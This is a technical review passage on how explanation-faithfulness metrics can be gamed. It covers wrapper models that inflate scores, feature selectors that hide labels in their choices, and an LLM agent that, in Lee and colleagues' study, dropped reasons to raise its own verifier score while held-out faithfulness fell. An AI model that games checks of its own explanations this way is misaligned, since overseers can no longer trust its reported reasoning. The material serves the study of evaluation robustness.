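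All of these checks delete words, so they share any flaws deletion has. For a more independent test, Zhou and Shah gave the reviews random labels and inserted or replaced words to match, so that a classifier could succeed only by using those words. They measured how many of the planted words each explainer put at the top of its ranking. The search and LIME both found every inserted single word. When only the positive reviews received an extra sentence, the search ranked 92 percent of the planted words at the top, compared with 84 percent for LIME. When both classes received one, the figures were 67 percent for the search, 72 percent for LIME and 70 percent for the plain gradient, although the gradient had less than a third of the search's score on the optimized metric. Zhou and Shah argue that such failures occur because deleting words from a review doesn't turn it into a review of the other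 class. The search led consistently in the metric scores but had mixed results when the right answer was known, so optimizing the metric did not make its explanations clearly worse than LIME's.

Zhou and Shah recommend using the search because of what they call the definition-evaluation duality. Any metric defines an explainer that returns the best-scoring explanation, and any explainer defines a metric that scores explanations by how close they are to its output. Someone who rejects a new method because it scores below LIME on comprehensiveness therefore has to say why the explanation with the highest comprehensiveness isn't the best one.

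Goodhart's law suggests that a metric might correctly rank LIME above random guessing and still give its highest score to something worse than LIME. Zhou and Shah's results are good evidence that this mostly didn't happen for one classifier on short sentences, with a search that could only reorder words, not change the model.

### Near-perfect scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues changed the model and kept the explanations the same. Their method relies on whole reviews being easy to tell from fragments, which are either the highlighted words alone or the review without them. They trained a second network, the case detector, to recognize which of these three kinds of input it is given and, for fragments, which label the explanation was for. With two labels there are five cases, one for whole reviews and two for each label.

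A wrapper then passes whole reviews to the original model, so predictions on real reviews stay the same. If the model predicted positive for the full review, the wrapper returns a probability of 1 for positive when it receives only the highlighted words, and 0 when it receives the review without them.

In their example, a model gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive. Removing the highlighted words lowers this to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper lowers the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum for this review. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels f(x) and leaves f(x_R) − f(x∖R), which can't exceed 1. The table gives this combined score on a set of movie reviews, with a tenth of each review highlighted.

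| Source of the highlights | Original model | Wrapped model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | −0.05 | 0.77 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, LIME's score rose from 0.16 to a perfect 1.00. On all five datasets, random highlights on the wrapped model outscored every real method on the original one. The wrapped model does behave differently on fragments, and the metric measures this correctly. But people want to know how a model handles real reviews, and the wrapper doesn't change its behavior on those.

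An explainer for a fixed model can't add a wrapper to it. But when training also adjusts the model, as in UNIREX, the model can learn a milder version of the same trick. High scores are then weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. They are also weak evidence when a company supplies both a model and the faithfulness scores of its explanations, unless someone else can inspect the model.

Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, the evaluator that exposed L2X in the cardiomegaly experiments. EVAL-X is trained on fragments of inputs. They counted an explanation as a failure if EVAL-X's accuracy in predicting the label from the highlighted words was more than 10 percent below the original model's accuracy on the whole input.

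Their simpler construction takes the model's predicted label and highlights the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words, EVAL-X reached 83.7 percent accuracy, just enough to pass, compared with 92.5 percent for the model itself. With 100 words, it reached 92.4 percent. The other construction queries the evaluator and highlights any single word that makes it output the desired label. This matches the model's accuracy exactly. When they had no access to the evaluator, they trained four imitations of it and used a majority vote instead, which reached 91.0 percent with 100 words.

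The words most typical of a label are real evidence for it, so EVAL-X can reasonably predict the label from them. But these constructions are built without examining how the model reached its prediction. EVAL-X can catch a selector that hides the answer in a code the evaluator hasn't learned, but passing EVAL-X doesn't show that the model used the highlighted words.

### DeepFaith and its ten metrics

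An explanation that exploits one metric might fail another, so a natural defence is to use many metrics together. *DeepFaith* uses ten. For each input, it collects explanations from 8 to 14 existing methods, removes near-duplicates, and discards any explanation that falls below a cut-off on even one metric. The cut-off is set at roughly the bottom 13 to 22 percent, depending on the task. The explainer network first learns to imitate the remaining explanations. Training then shifts towards a loss that rewards correlation between the total importance assigned to a set of features and the change in the model's output when those features are removed.

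The evaluation uses the same ten metrics. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the explainer had the best average rank, or tied for it, every time. It didn't win on every metric. For one model of retinal scans, for example, KernelSHAP had a better score for deleting features in order of importance. (The appendix also prints identical results for two different image tasks, so at least one of those tables is wrong.)

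None of the tests uses independent ground truth, such as a planted shortcut. The closest is an example in which the explainer ranks age above gender for a model that predicts people's age group. The results therefore show that a network can learn to score well on these ten metrics in a single fast pass, but they do not show that its explanations are more faithful than those of lower-ranked methods. All ten metrics also work similarly, by removing or restoring features and recording the model's output, so an explainer that exploited the model's odd responses to partial inputs could score well on many of them at once.

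*DeepFaith* presents its training target as a theoretical substitute for ground truth, based on a theorem that one explanation is optimal on all ten metrics. The theorem assumes that a single list of importance scores best matches the effects of removing features for every collection of feature sets, but many models have no such list. Suppose a classifier treats "great" and "superb" as interchangeable, so that removing either one alone changes nothing and removing both lowers the output by 0.4. Removing "fun" always lowers it by 0.1. "Fun" needs a higher score than "superb" because removing it alone has a larger effect. But "superb" needs a higher score than "fun" because removing "great" and "superb" has a larger effect than removing "great" and "fun". No list can satisfy both conditions, and this kind of redundancy is common in text and images.

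A better test would be to train on some metrics and evaluate on others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Here the explainer and the target are the same model, so training changes both. Four of the paper's metrics alter the written reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake or cutting it short, and check whether the answer responds as it should. Training on one of these four improved another in only 45 of 72 cases on a science question set and 51 of 72 on a logic set. If the metrics were unrelated and scores rose or fell at random, we would expect about 36.

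Another metric removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this metric carried over better to metrics that leave the weights unchanged, improving them in 24 of 30 cases and 23 of 25. This suggests that the choice of training metric matters a good deal, and that a gain on one metric shouldn't count as a gain in faithfulness until others also improve.

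### How much optimization is too much

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze mathematically when optimizing a proxy backfires. They write the proxy score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error, and study the correlation between M and G among the candidates with the highest scores. Under a weak Goodhart effect, this correlation falls to zero, so further optimizing M does not improve G. Under a strong one, it becomes negative, so further optimizing M makes G worse.

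Which of these happens depends on how common very large errors are. If both G and ξ follow normal distributions, huge errors are so rare that the correlation weakens extremely slowly. If G has an upper limit and ξ follows a heavy-tailed power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the highest scores go to the candidates with the largest errors. The average value of G rises at first, then falls back to what a random choice would give.

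Even when the overall correlation between score and goal is 0.99, the distribution of errors greatly affects how strictly one can select on the score. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximations, selecting more strictly than the top 14 percent can become counterproductive if the errors are heavy-tailed. With normal errors, the score stays useful down to about the top one in 50 billion. They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. The correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8, but out of 100,000 versions, the one with the best proxy score achieved only 986 on the true goal, when 56,539 was possible.

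Comprehensiveness and sufficiency lie between −1 and 1, so their errors can't be heavy-tailed. But the theorems for heavy-tailed errors also assume that the error is independent of the goal, and without that assumption a bounded score can fail in the same way. Suppose the faithfulness of candidate explanations is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A metric's score equals faithfulness for 999 of every 1,000 candidates, but is 1 for the remaining candidate, however unfaithful it is. Across all candidates, the correlation between score and faithfulness is 0.998.

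| Candidates searched | Chance of including a false perfect score | Average faithfulness of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.50 |

This metric would probably look flawless if tested on a few hundred ordinary explanations, but a learned explainer may try far more than that during training.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, gives some idea of how often optimizing a proxy improves performance on the true goal and then worsens it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained systems on proxy rewards in small simulated environments where they also knew the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments.

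They explain this geometrically. Each policy, or way of behaving, corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and training moves that point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point in broadly similar directions, both rise at first. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy. This is more likely when the proxy is a poor match for the true reward and when optimization goes further.

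Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping early, which prevented the fall in every experiment. However, stopping early lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also requires an upper limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward.

The 19.3 percent figure depends on the environments and rewards that Karwowski and colleagues sampled, so it doesn't apply to explainers. Their geometric proof doesn't apply either, because it requires both rewards to be linear functions of how often a policy takes each action, and faithfulness isn't such a function. But the same rise and fall can occur with explanations. In the smoothing experiment by Yeh and colleagues, stability kept improving after infidelity had begun to get worse. As with rewards, the proxy score can't show when to stop, so developers need to track a separate measure, such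 as performance on planted features, throughout training.

Anyone checking for gaming also needs to know how strongly training pushes on the score. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studied a language-model agent that designs machine-learning systems and gives reasons for its choices, such as that a certain feature matters. The score tests each reason by undoing the choice, for instance by removing the feature, then retraining the system and measuring how far accuracy drops. In the agent's usual configuration, the score's contribution to the search objective was less than 9 percent of the typical variation in accuracy. The agent therefore had almost no incentive to game the score, so finding no gaming there would have been little evidence that the score resists optimization.

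Because the score is averaged over reasons, the agent can raise it by leaving out empty ones. Dropping one empty reason out of eight raises the average by a seventh. The agent didn't do this even when the score dominated the objective, which Lee and colleagues attribute largely to short runs and to feedback that left out the number of reasons. But when the agent could test features before committing to its reasons, on four of the six tasks it gave fewer reasons, a larger share of them passed, and faithfulness scores on held-out data declined. Lee and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, since they used one model and three random seeds, and the way the score treats small systems may explain part of the decline.

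## How can a feature selector hide the answer in its choice of features?

A selector can hide the answer by classifying the input itself and encoding the label in the positions of the features it shows. This can happen whenever the network that scores the selections can learn the code. An independent scorer prevents the crudest codes, but subtler ones can still work.

### A selector and a predictor trained together

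L2X (short for "learning to explain") and INVASE are two early methods of this kind. In each training step, the selector receives the whole input and gives every feature a number. INVASE treats each number as a probability and flips a weighted coin to decide whether to keep that feature. L2X draws a fixed number of features, k. Both methods blank out the remaining features, and the predictor assigns a probability to each possible label from what it receives. Training then adjusts both networks to maximize

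$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_\beta(s\mid x)}\Bigl[\log p_\theta\bigl(y \mid m(x,s)\bigr)-\lambda\,\|s\|_0\Bigr]$$

Here q is the selector, p is the predictor, s is the list of features to keep, and m(x, s) is the input with the other features blanked out. The first term favors a high probability for the correct label y, and the second applies a penalty of λ for each feature kept. L2X has no such penalty because k already caps the number of features.

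The objective only requires the predictor to get the label right from its input, which includes the positions of the blanks. The features shown therefore don't have to contain the evidence for the label.

Suppose the task is to recognize handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. The selector receives the whole image, so it can work out the digit. It then keeps the first pixel of the top row if the digit is 0, the second if it is 1, and so on up to the tenth pixel for a 9. These pixels are black in almost every image, so their values don't help identify the digit. But the predictor can learn that the digit is a 2 whenever the third pixel is visible.

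If λ is 0.01 and the selector always recognizes the digit, this code scores log(1) − 0.01, or −0.01. A selector that doesn't use the code might keep 40 pixels along the pen strokes, and the predictor might then give the correct digit a probability of 0.95. That scores log(0.95) − 0.40, or about −0.45. Training therefore favours the code, although a person looking at the explanation would see one black pixel in the top row.

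### Why the code is the best solution

Jethani and colleagues proved that this is no accident of the example. Their first lemma applies when the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features. At the optimum of the objective above, the selector then keeps at most one feature per input. The proof counts the available signals. With D features, the number of different selections containing at most j of them is

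$$\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{D}{i}$$

For j = 1, there are D + 1 possible selections, which is enough to give each class its own. Predictions from such a code are perfect, so keeping more features increases the penalty without improving accuracy.

A version of the lemma covers uncertain labels by letting each selection stand for a set of probabilities instead of a class. With 784 pixels and two classes, a selector can encode 785 levels of confidence while selecting at most one pixel.

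The second lemma concerns features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is informative. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. Suppose one selector passes the troponin result and the relevant image to its predictor, and another passes only the image. The second selector's predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so it predicts equally well. The second selector therefore scores higher because it uses one feature fewer, even though troponin matters for every patient. The proof assumes that each branch (here, a normal or abnormal troponin result) uses a different set of features, since otherwise the selection would not reveal the branch.

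Jethani and colleagues tested this on three versions of their synthetic data, in which the eleventh feature selects the branch. They included a control, BASE-X, which uses the same optimization as their method, REAL-X, except that it trains its two networks together.

| Method | How often it selected the branch feature | Share of its selections that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24–62% | 19–22% |
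| INVASE | 38–47% | 1–3% |
| BASE-X | 25–35% | 1–2% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 3–11% |

The lemma implies a rate of zero for the jointly trained methods. Jethani and colleagues attribute the higher rates to incomplete training in INVASE and, in L2X, to a limit on the number of features that was high enough to include the branch feature without a penalty.

### An evaluator that cannot learn the code

Training a new predictor on the selected features doesn't reveal whether the selector has hidden the answer in its choices. The new predictor sees the same selections paired with the same labels, so it learns the code too and does well. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) shows that the reverse check, which gives a new predictor only the features that were not selected, also fails. That predictor does badly when the deciding feature was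 selected, so the explanation gets a top score whether or not the selector also concealed a branch feature.

EVAL-X avoids the problem by training its predictor on random selections. In each training example, it keeps each feature with a probability of one half and learns to predict the label from what remains. Because the selections don't depend on the input, their positions carry no information about the label, and the predictor has no code to learn. With enough data and a flexible enough network, EVAL-X outputs the probability of the label given only the values of the visible features. REAL-X trains its selector using a predictor trained in the same way.

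The table shows the accuracy of each method on the MNIST digits, with its own predictor and then with EVAL-X. A model that saw the whole image was right 97.8 percent of the time.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X achieved its 96.0 percent with a single pixel per image. Jethani and colleagues tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels and kept the smallest one whose accuracy was within 5 percent of the full model's. This is a sensible way to find a concise explanation, but when a selector can encode the answer in its choice of pixels, it favors the code that needs the fewest pixels.

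The result for L2X is decisive, because the brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits with 96 percent accuracy. The figures for INVASE are harder to interpret. It selected much the same pixels for every digit, and a selection that never changes can't encode the answer. EVAL-X may also underrate sparse selections, since it trains on images with about half their pixels visible. To check its accuracy, Jethani and colleagues trained 2,048 models on each synthetic dataset, one for every possible subset of the eleven features. EVAL-X's scores were close but slightly too low, and REAL-X came first by both measures. The same check isn't possible on the digit images, because 784 pixels have too many subsets to train a model for each.

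REAL-X also lost seven points on MNIST, although its predictor and EVAL-X are trained the same way. This is probably because its selector learned to exploit errors specific to its own predictor.

On the chest X-rays, EVAL-X's accuracy was close to guessing with the selections from L2X, INVASE (52.3 percent) and BASE-X (51.7 percent). Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected blocks gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The ranking shows that REAL-X found evidence a doctor could use, but not that any particular classifier uses that evidence.

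On the synthetic data, up to 11 percent of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with no more than 2 percent for BASE-X. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to the independent predictor having to handle random selections. Someone looking for a hidden flaw would usually accept a few extra features in exchange for never missing the branch feature.

### Explaining the data or explaining a model

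All of these networks learned from recorded labels, so their selections explain the data by showing which features predict the recorded diagnosis. When the networks train on a classifier's outputs instead, the evaluator must train on them too. Otherwise it would test whether the features predict the recorded diagnosis rather than the classifier's outputs.

Even then, the selected features may predict the classifier's output without being the features it uses. Suppose a hospital that treats many heart patients adds a small tag to its X-rays, and a classifier ignores the tag and measures the heart. A selector with a sparsity penalty may select the tag because it takes up fewer pixels than the heart and predicts the classifier's output nearly as well. The selector isn't encoding the answer in its choice of features, and EVAL-X would rightly score the tag as informative. Erasing the tag and running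 the classifier again would show that the classifier doesn't use it.

In a third use, the selector and predictor together are the deployed model, and the selection is supposed to show what the combined system relied on. If the selector encodes the answer in its choice of features, the selection is misleading, because the system classified the whole image and then displayed a single pixel.

### Leaving out the evidence against

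An explanation can also mislead without encoding the answer, by showing only the evidence on one side. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note that reads "denies chest pain". Given the whole note, the patient has a 55 percent chance of readmission. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance appears to be 80 percent.

This can happen with any method that scores features separately for each class, including LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP. Such a method gives low scores to words that count against the chosen class, so they are left out when the reader sees only the top few. If the chosen class is the true label, the selected words can predict the label better than the whole note does, which is why the paper calls this label leakage. An explainer that doesn't receive the true label can't, on average, select features that predict it better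 than the whole input does. But if it explains the model's predicted class, in individual cases it can still make that class look more likely than it is.

The paper's remedy is to score a selection by how well it preserves the probabilities of all the classes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(F(y\mid x)\,\|\,F(y\mid x_S)\bigr)$$

F(y | x) is the distribution of labels given the whole input, and F(y | x_S) is the distribution given only the selected features. The divergence is zero when the two agree. For the hospital note, a selection that includes "denies" and leaves the chance at 55 percent scores 0, and the one that raises it to 80 percent scores about 0.16, which is worse. REAL-X already works this way, and the paper adds versions of SHAP and FastSHAP that do the same. It also reports that popular methods leak labels on clinical data, though the measurements depend on a trained evaluator. Puli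 and colleagues say that in its experiment on retinal images, errors in the evaluator made small selections look better than the full image.

### What counts as encoding

The digit code and the missing troponin result look like different faults, and Puli and colleagues give a definition that covers both. An explanation consists of a set of features v and their values a. Let E_v = 1 mean that the selector chose the set v. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

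$$q(y \mid x_v=a,\;E_v=1)\;\neq\;q(y \mid x_v=a)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the label given the values shown. The left-hand side is also conditioned on the selector's choice to show them. If the two differ, the choice itself carries information about the label, and that information comes from features the reader can't see.

One of their examples uses three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label matches coin a 90 percent of the time. If c is tails, it matches coin b 90 percent of the time. A selector is encoding if it shows only coin a when c is heads and only coin b when c is tails. Someone who knows only the value of coin a can predict the label with 70 percent accuracy, because coin a is irrelevant half the time. Someone who also knows that the selector chose coin a can infer that c is heads, which raises the accuracy to 90 percent.

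EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log-probability it gives to the correct label. In this example, we can calculate the scores of a perfectly trained EVAL-X exactly. The last column shows the score from STRIPE-X, a corrected version of EVAL-X.

| What the selector shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin c and the deciding coin | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The deciding coin only | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
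| Always coin a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always coin c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The non-encoding explanation with two coins has the best EVAL-X score. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score is never encoding. But if developers allow only one coin, the encoding explanation scores higher than both non-encoding ones. EVAL-X can't learn the code, but the deciding coin's value still predicts the label better than a fixed coin's does.

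REAL-X optimizes nearly the same quantity, so it has the same weakness. When Puli and colleagues restricted it to one feature on similar synthetic data, it left out the branch feature on at least 80 percent of inputs. They also built pictures containing two animal photographs, where a patch of colour determines which photograph supplies the label, dog or cat. When restricted to one patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal and left out the colour on every picture. Its perfect record in the earlier experiments therefore depended on being allowed to select more features.

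STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I(E_v;\,y \mid x_v=a)\bigr]$$

The term I is the mutual information between the selector's choice and the label, given the values shown. It is zero for every non-encoding explanation. In the coin example, it is about 0.10 for the deciding coin alone. If its weight α is large enough, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. Puli and colleagues set α to 20. In practice, trained models estimate both parts of the score, and an error in estimating the information can give a non-encoding explanation a low score.

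Encoding can occur without a predictor trained alongside the selector. Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 short reviews describing a day with one adjective and a film with another. Each review ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had based its answer on. On more than 70 percent of the reviews, it gave the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied. People might well answer the same way, since the adjective seems to be the reason. But a reader who sees only an adjective such as "hollow" can't tell that a different closing sentence would have changed the answer.

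Systems that classify text from extracted passages, called rationales, can use cruder codes. Hsia and colleagues describe an extractor that outputs a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. A classifier trained with it can recover the label perfectly from the punctuation mark. Private codes in text explanations of activations arise in a similar way. A related problem, concept leakage, affects models that first score an input on concepts chosen by people and then predict the label from those scores alone. If developers train both stages together and allow any score between 0 and 1, the first stage can signal two different diagnoses by scoring "enlarged heart" as 0.81 or 0.83, while a reader sees the same concept both times. Jethani and colleagues warn that explainers that output the weights of a simple linear model could hide the answer in those weights.

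### Choosing features without seeing the rest

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, set a stricter standard, under which the choice of features must reveal nothing about the label or the values of the hidden features. They prove that a selector meets this standard only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values of the features it shows.

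Under this standard, if every combination of feature values is possible, a selector that may show only one feature has to choose it without using the input. In the coin example, the selector can't choose between a and b without using c, and if it uses c, it has to show c. An explainer that picks the single most important feature for each input therefore can't meet the standard.

To test existing methods, Oosterhuis and colleagues used ten random bits arranged in five pairs. The label is the square of the number of pairs in which both bits are 1. They calculated the lowest error possible without leakage for each number of features shown. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all had errors below this limit, so all four leaked. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two bits. There are 56 ways to show at most two of ten bits, more than enough to give each of the label's six possible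 values its own code. The methods were trained and tested on the same 1,024 inputs, which makes codes easier to exploit than on new data.

Their own method, SUWR, meets the standard by construction. It starts with every feature hidden and chooses the first one to reveal without seeing any values. It uses the values revealed so far to decide whether to stop or reveal another feature, and it never hides a revealed feature. On the three benchmark datasets with a branch feature, it always selected that feature and found at least 97 percent of the relevant features overall. On one of these datasets, a fifth of its selections were irrelevant.

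The guarantee covers the third use described above, in which the selector and predictor are the model. Someone who trains SUWR to imitate another classifier knows exactly what SUWR relied on, but the classifier may have relied on something else. SUWR also runs the selector once per step, which becomes slow for large inputs unless each step reveals many features.

### Replacing blanks with random values

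In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) try to remove the code while still training both networks together. They extend the analysis of branch features to any feature that matters only through the range it falls in. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of hot drinks when the temperature is below 20°C and on sales of iced drinks otherwise. If the method replaces hidden features with zero, the predictor can learn that a zero for temperature means a warm day. The selector can then hide the temperature on every warm day without losing accuracy.

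They prove that a jointly trained pair can always hide such a feature at least as often as it falls in its most common range. That rate is 50 percent in the benchmark, where the branch feature is positive half the time. INVASE selected the feature about 51 percent of the time and L2X about 58 percent, close to the prediction. Unlike the earlier lemma, the theorem doesn't need each branch to use a different set of features.

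Hide&Seek avoids blanks altogether. Its selector gives each feature a weight m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1-m_j)\,\hat{x}_j$$

where x̂ is a value of the same feature taken at random from the training data. A hidden temperature now looks like some other day's temperature, so the predictor can't easily tell that it is hidden. The penalty on the weights starts near zero and grows during training, which lets the networks learn to predict before they have to be concise.

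On the three benchmark datasets with a branch feature, Hide&Seek selected that feature in nearly every case. It found 97 to 99 percent of the relevant features, and 3 to 4 percent of its selections were irrelevant. REAL-X found 88 to 98 percent of the relevant features, and 4 to 15 percent of its selections were irrelevant. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train and explain 10,000 examples, while REAL-X took 76.

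The selector chooses features after seeing all their values, which violates the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues. This undermines the paper's claim that leakage is impossible in an idealized version of the method, where each feature is either fully shown or fully replaced, and the replacements follow the correct distribution given the features shown. The paper argues that the predictor's input then has the same distribution as real data, so there is nothing to decode, but this reasoning requires the choice of features to be fixed in advance.

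Leakage can still improve a selector's score. Suppose the label records whether four fair coins show an even number of heads, and the selector is penalized 0.2 for each coin it shows. Any three coins give no information about the label, so a selector that doesn't leak the label should show all four or none. Another selector shows the first coin only when it is heads and the label is "even", or tails and the label is "odd", and otherwise replaces it with a random flip. The first coin's displayed value then matches the label 75 percent of the time.

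| What the selector shows | Prediction loss | Cost of coins shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four coins | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The first coin, when it matches the label | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

The leaking selector has the lowest loss, even though the replacements follow exactly the right distribution. *Hide&Seek* acknowledges the same problem in its appendix for a related way of generating replacements, whose guarantee fails when the features are chosen based on the data.

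Replacing unselected features with random values is still an improvement over blanking them. With blanks, the selector can omit a branch feature without losing accuracy, so doing so improves its score under any sparsity penalty. With random values, the code is noisy, and omitting the feature helps only when a faithful explanation would incur a large penalty. The benchmark is a poor test of that case because its labels never depend on more than five features and the penalty was only about 0.03 per feature.

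Ellinson and colleagues also tested Hide&Seek on real credit-card records with artificial labels and many strongly correlated features. It still found 87 to 96 percent of the relevant features in the three cases with a branch feature, but 28 to 39 percent of its selections were irrelevant. On MNIST, they used only 3s and 8s, judged the explanations by eye, and noted that Hide&Seek and REAL-X both highlighted the left-hand curves that separate the two digits. They didn't score the selections with an independent evaluator such as EVAL-X, the test that exposed L2X on the same images.

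## Is an explainer safer when it is trained to imitate a slower, trusted method?

An explainer trained to imitate a slower method is safer than one trained to give stable, sparse or plausible explanations, because it scores best by reproducing that method's explanations. But it can only be as faithful as the method it copies, and its accuracy drops on inputs unlike its training data.

### Learning from noisy estimates

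The slower method (the teacher) usually computes Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) calls them the de facto standard for explanation because no other way of dividing credit satisfies four axioms. The axioms require that the scores add up to the total change in the model's output, that interchangeable features get equal scores, that a feature that never affects the output gets zero, and that when two models' outputs are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two models.

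Exact Shapley values take too long to compute, so Covert and colleagues make one rough estimate ã(x) for each training input x. They then train a network a_θ to predict the estimates by minimizing the squared error. For a single input, let ā(x) be the average estimate over many repeated runs. The expected error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|a_\theta(x)-\tilde a(x)\|^2=\|a_\theta(x)-\bar a(x)\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\tilde a(x)-\bar a(x)\|^2$$

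The cross term is zero because the estimates' deviations from their mean average out to zero. The last term is the noise in the estimates, which the network can't change, so the error is lowest when the network outputs ā(x). If the estimates are unbiased, ā(x) is the true Shapley value.

Suppose the true value for the hospital tag is 0.25 and the estimator returns 0.10 or 0.40 equally often. If the network predicts c, its expected squared error is (c − 0.25)² + 0.0225, which is lowest at c = 0.25, even though no single estimate equals 0.25. If the estimator returned 0.15 or 0.45 instead, the network would learn 0.30, and more data would not correct the error.

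A constant explainer, which is perfectly stable, does badly on this objective whenever the correct explanations differ between inputs. The explainer and its scorer also can't develop a private code, as they did in L2X, because the targets are fixed before training starts.

### FastSHAP's version without targets

*FastSHAP* skips the estimates and trains directly on the model's responses. At each step it draws an input x, a class y and a random set S of features, and minimizes

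$$\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y)\Bigr)^2$$

Here v(S) is the output for class y when only the features in S are visible, and φ is the explainer's list of scores. The scores of the visible features should add up to the change in output that those features cause, and the scores of all the features must add up to the full change. The sets S are drawn at random, and most are very small or very large. Jethani and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the optimal explainer outputs exactly the Shapley values.

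The earlier two-region X-ray example shows why. The heart's outline alone raised the output by 0.2, the tag alone by 0.3, and both together by 0.4. Fitting each region separately gives scores of 0.2 and 0.3, but they have to add up to 0.4. Subtracting half of the 0.1 excess from each gives the Shapley values, 0.15 and 0.25.

### How close the imitations get

On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match the accuracy of a single pass of FastSHAP. Covert and colleagues trained a network on KernelSHAP estimates for photographs divided into 196 patches. Each estimate used 512 samples, but the network's error was similar to KernelSHAP's with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. The network can be more accurate than its training targets because it averages out the noise across similar images. When they used an estimator with a known bias, the results were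 poor, as the theory predicts. With the same amount of computation, their method was about as accurate as FastSHAP.

Text is harder. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained two classifiers built on the language model BERT, one that judges restaurant reviews from Yelp and one that judges whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset). The teacher was a slow sampling method, and the table shows how well each method's ranking of the words correlated with the teacher's.

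| Method | Time per Yelp review | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 3.5 s | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 33 s | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 123 s | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Learned explainer | under 0.05 s | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Teacher, run again | 184 s | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Yang and colleagues also masked the words each method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. By this test, the learned explainer was more faithful than KernelSHAP with 200 samples but less faithful than KernelSHAP with 2,000 or 8,000. On Yelp, it agreed with the teacher more closely than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples did, but it was worse at finding the words the classifier relied on. Measuring agreement with a teacher therefore can't replace testing explanations on the model.

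The training loss can also be low when the ranking is poor. Two runs of KernelSHAP with 25 samples on Yelp had an average squared difference that rounds to 0.00, but their rankings correlated at only 0.04. Most words in a long review have scores near zero, so an explainer can keep its squared error small without finding the few that matter. Yang and colleagues therefore treat rank correlation as the main measure. (Their squared error for the learned explainer on Yelp is over a thousand times lower than the error between two runs of the teacher. Even a perfect explainer could only halve that error, since the run it is compared with is still noisy, so the two figures are probably on different scales.)

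### Bad explanations behind a good average

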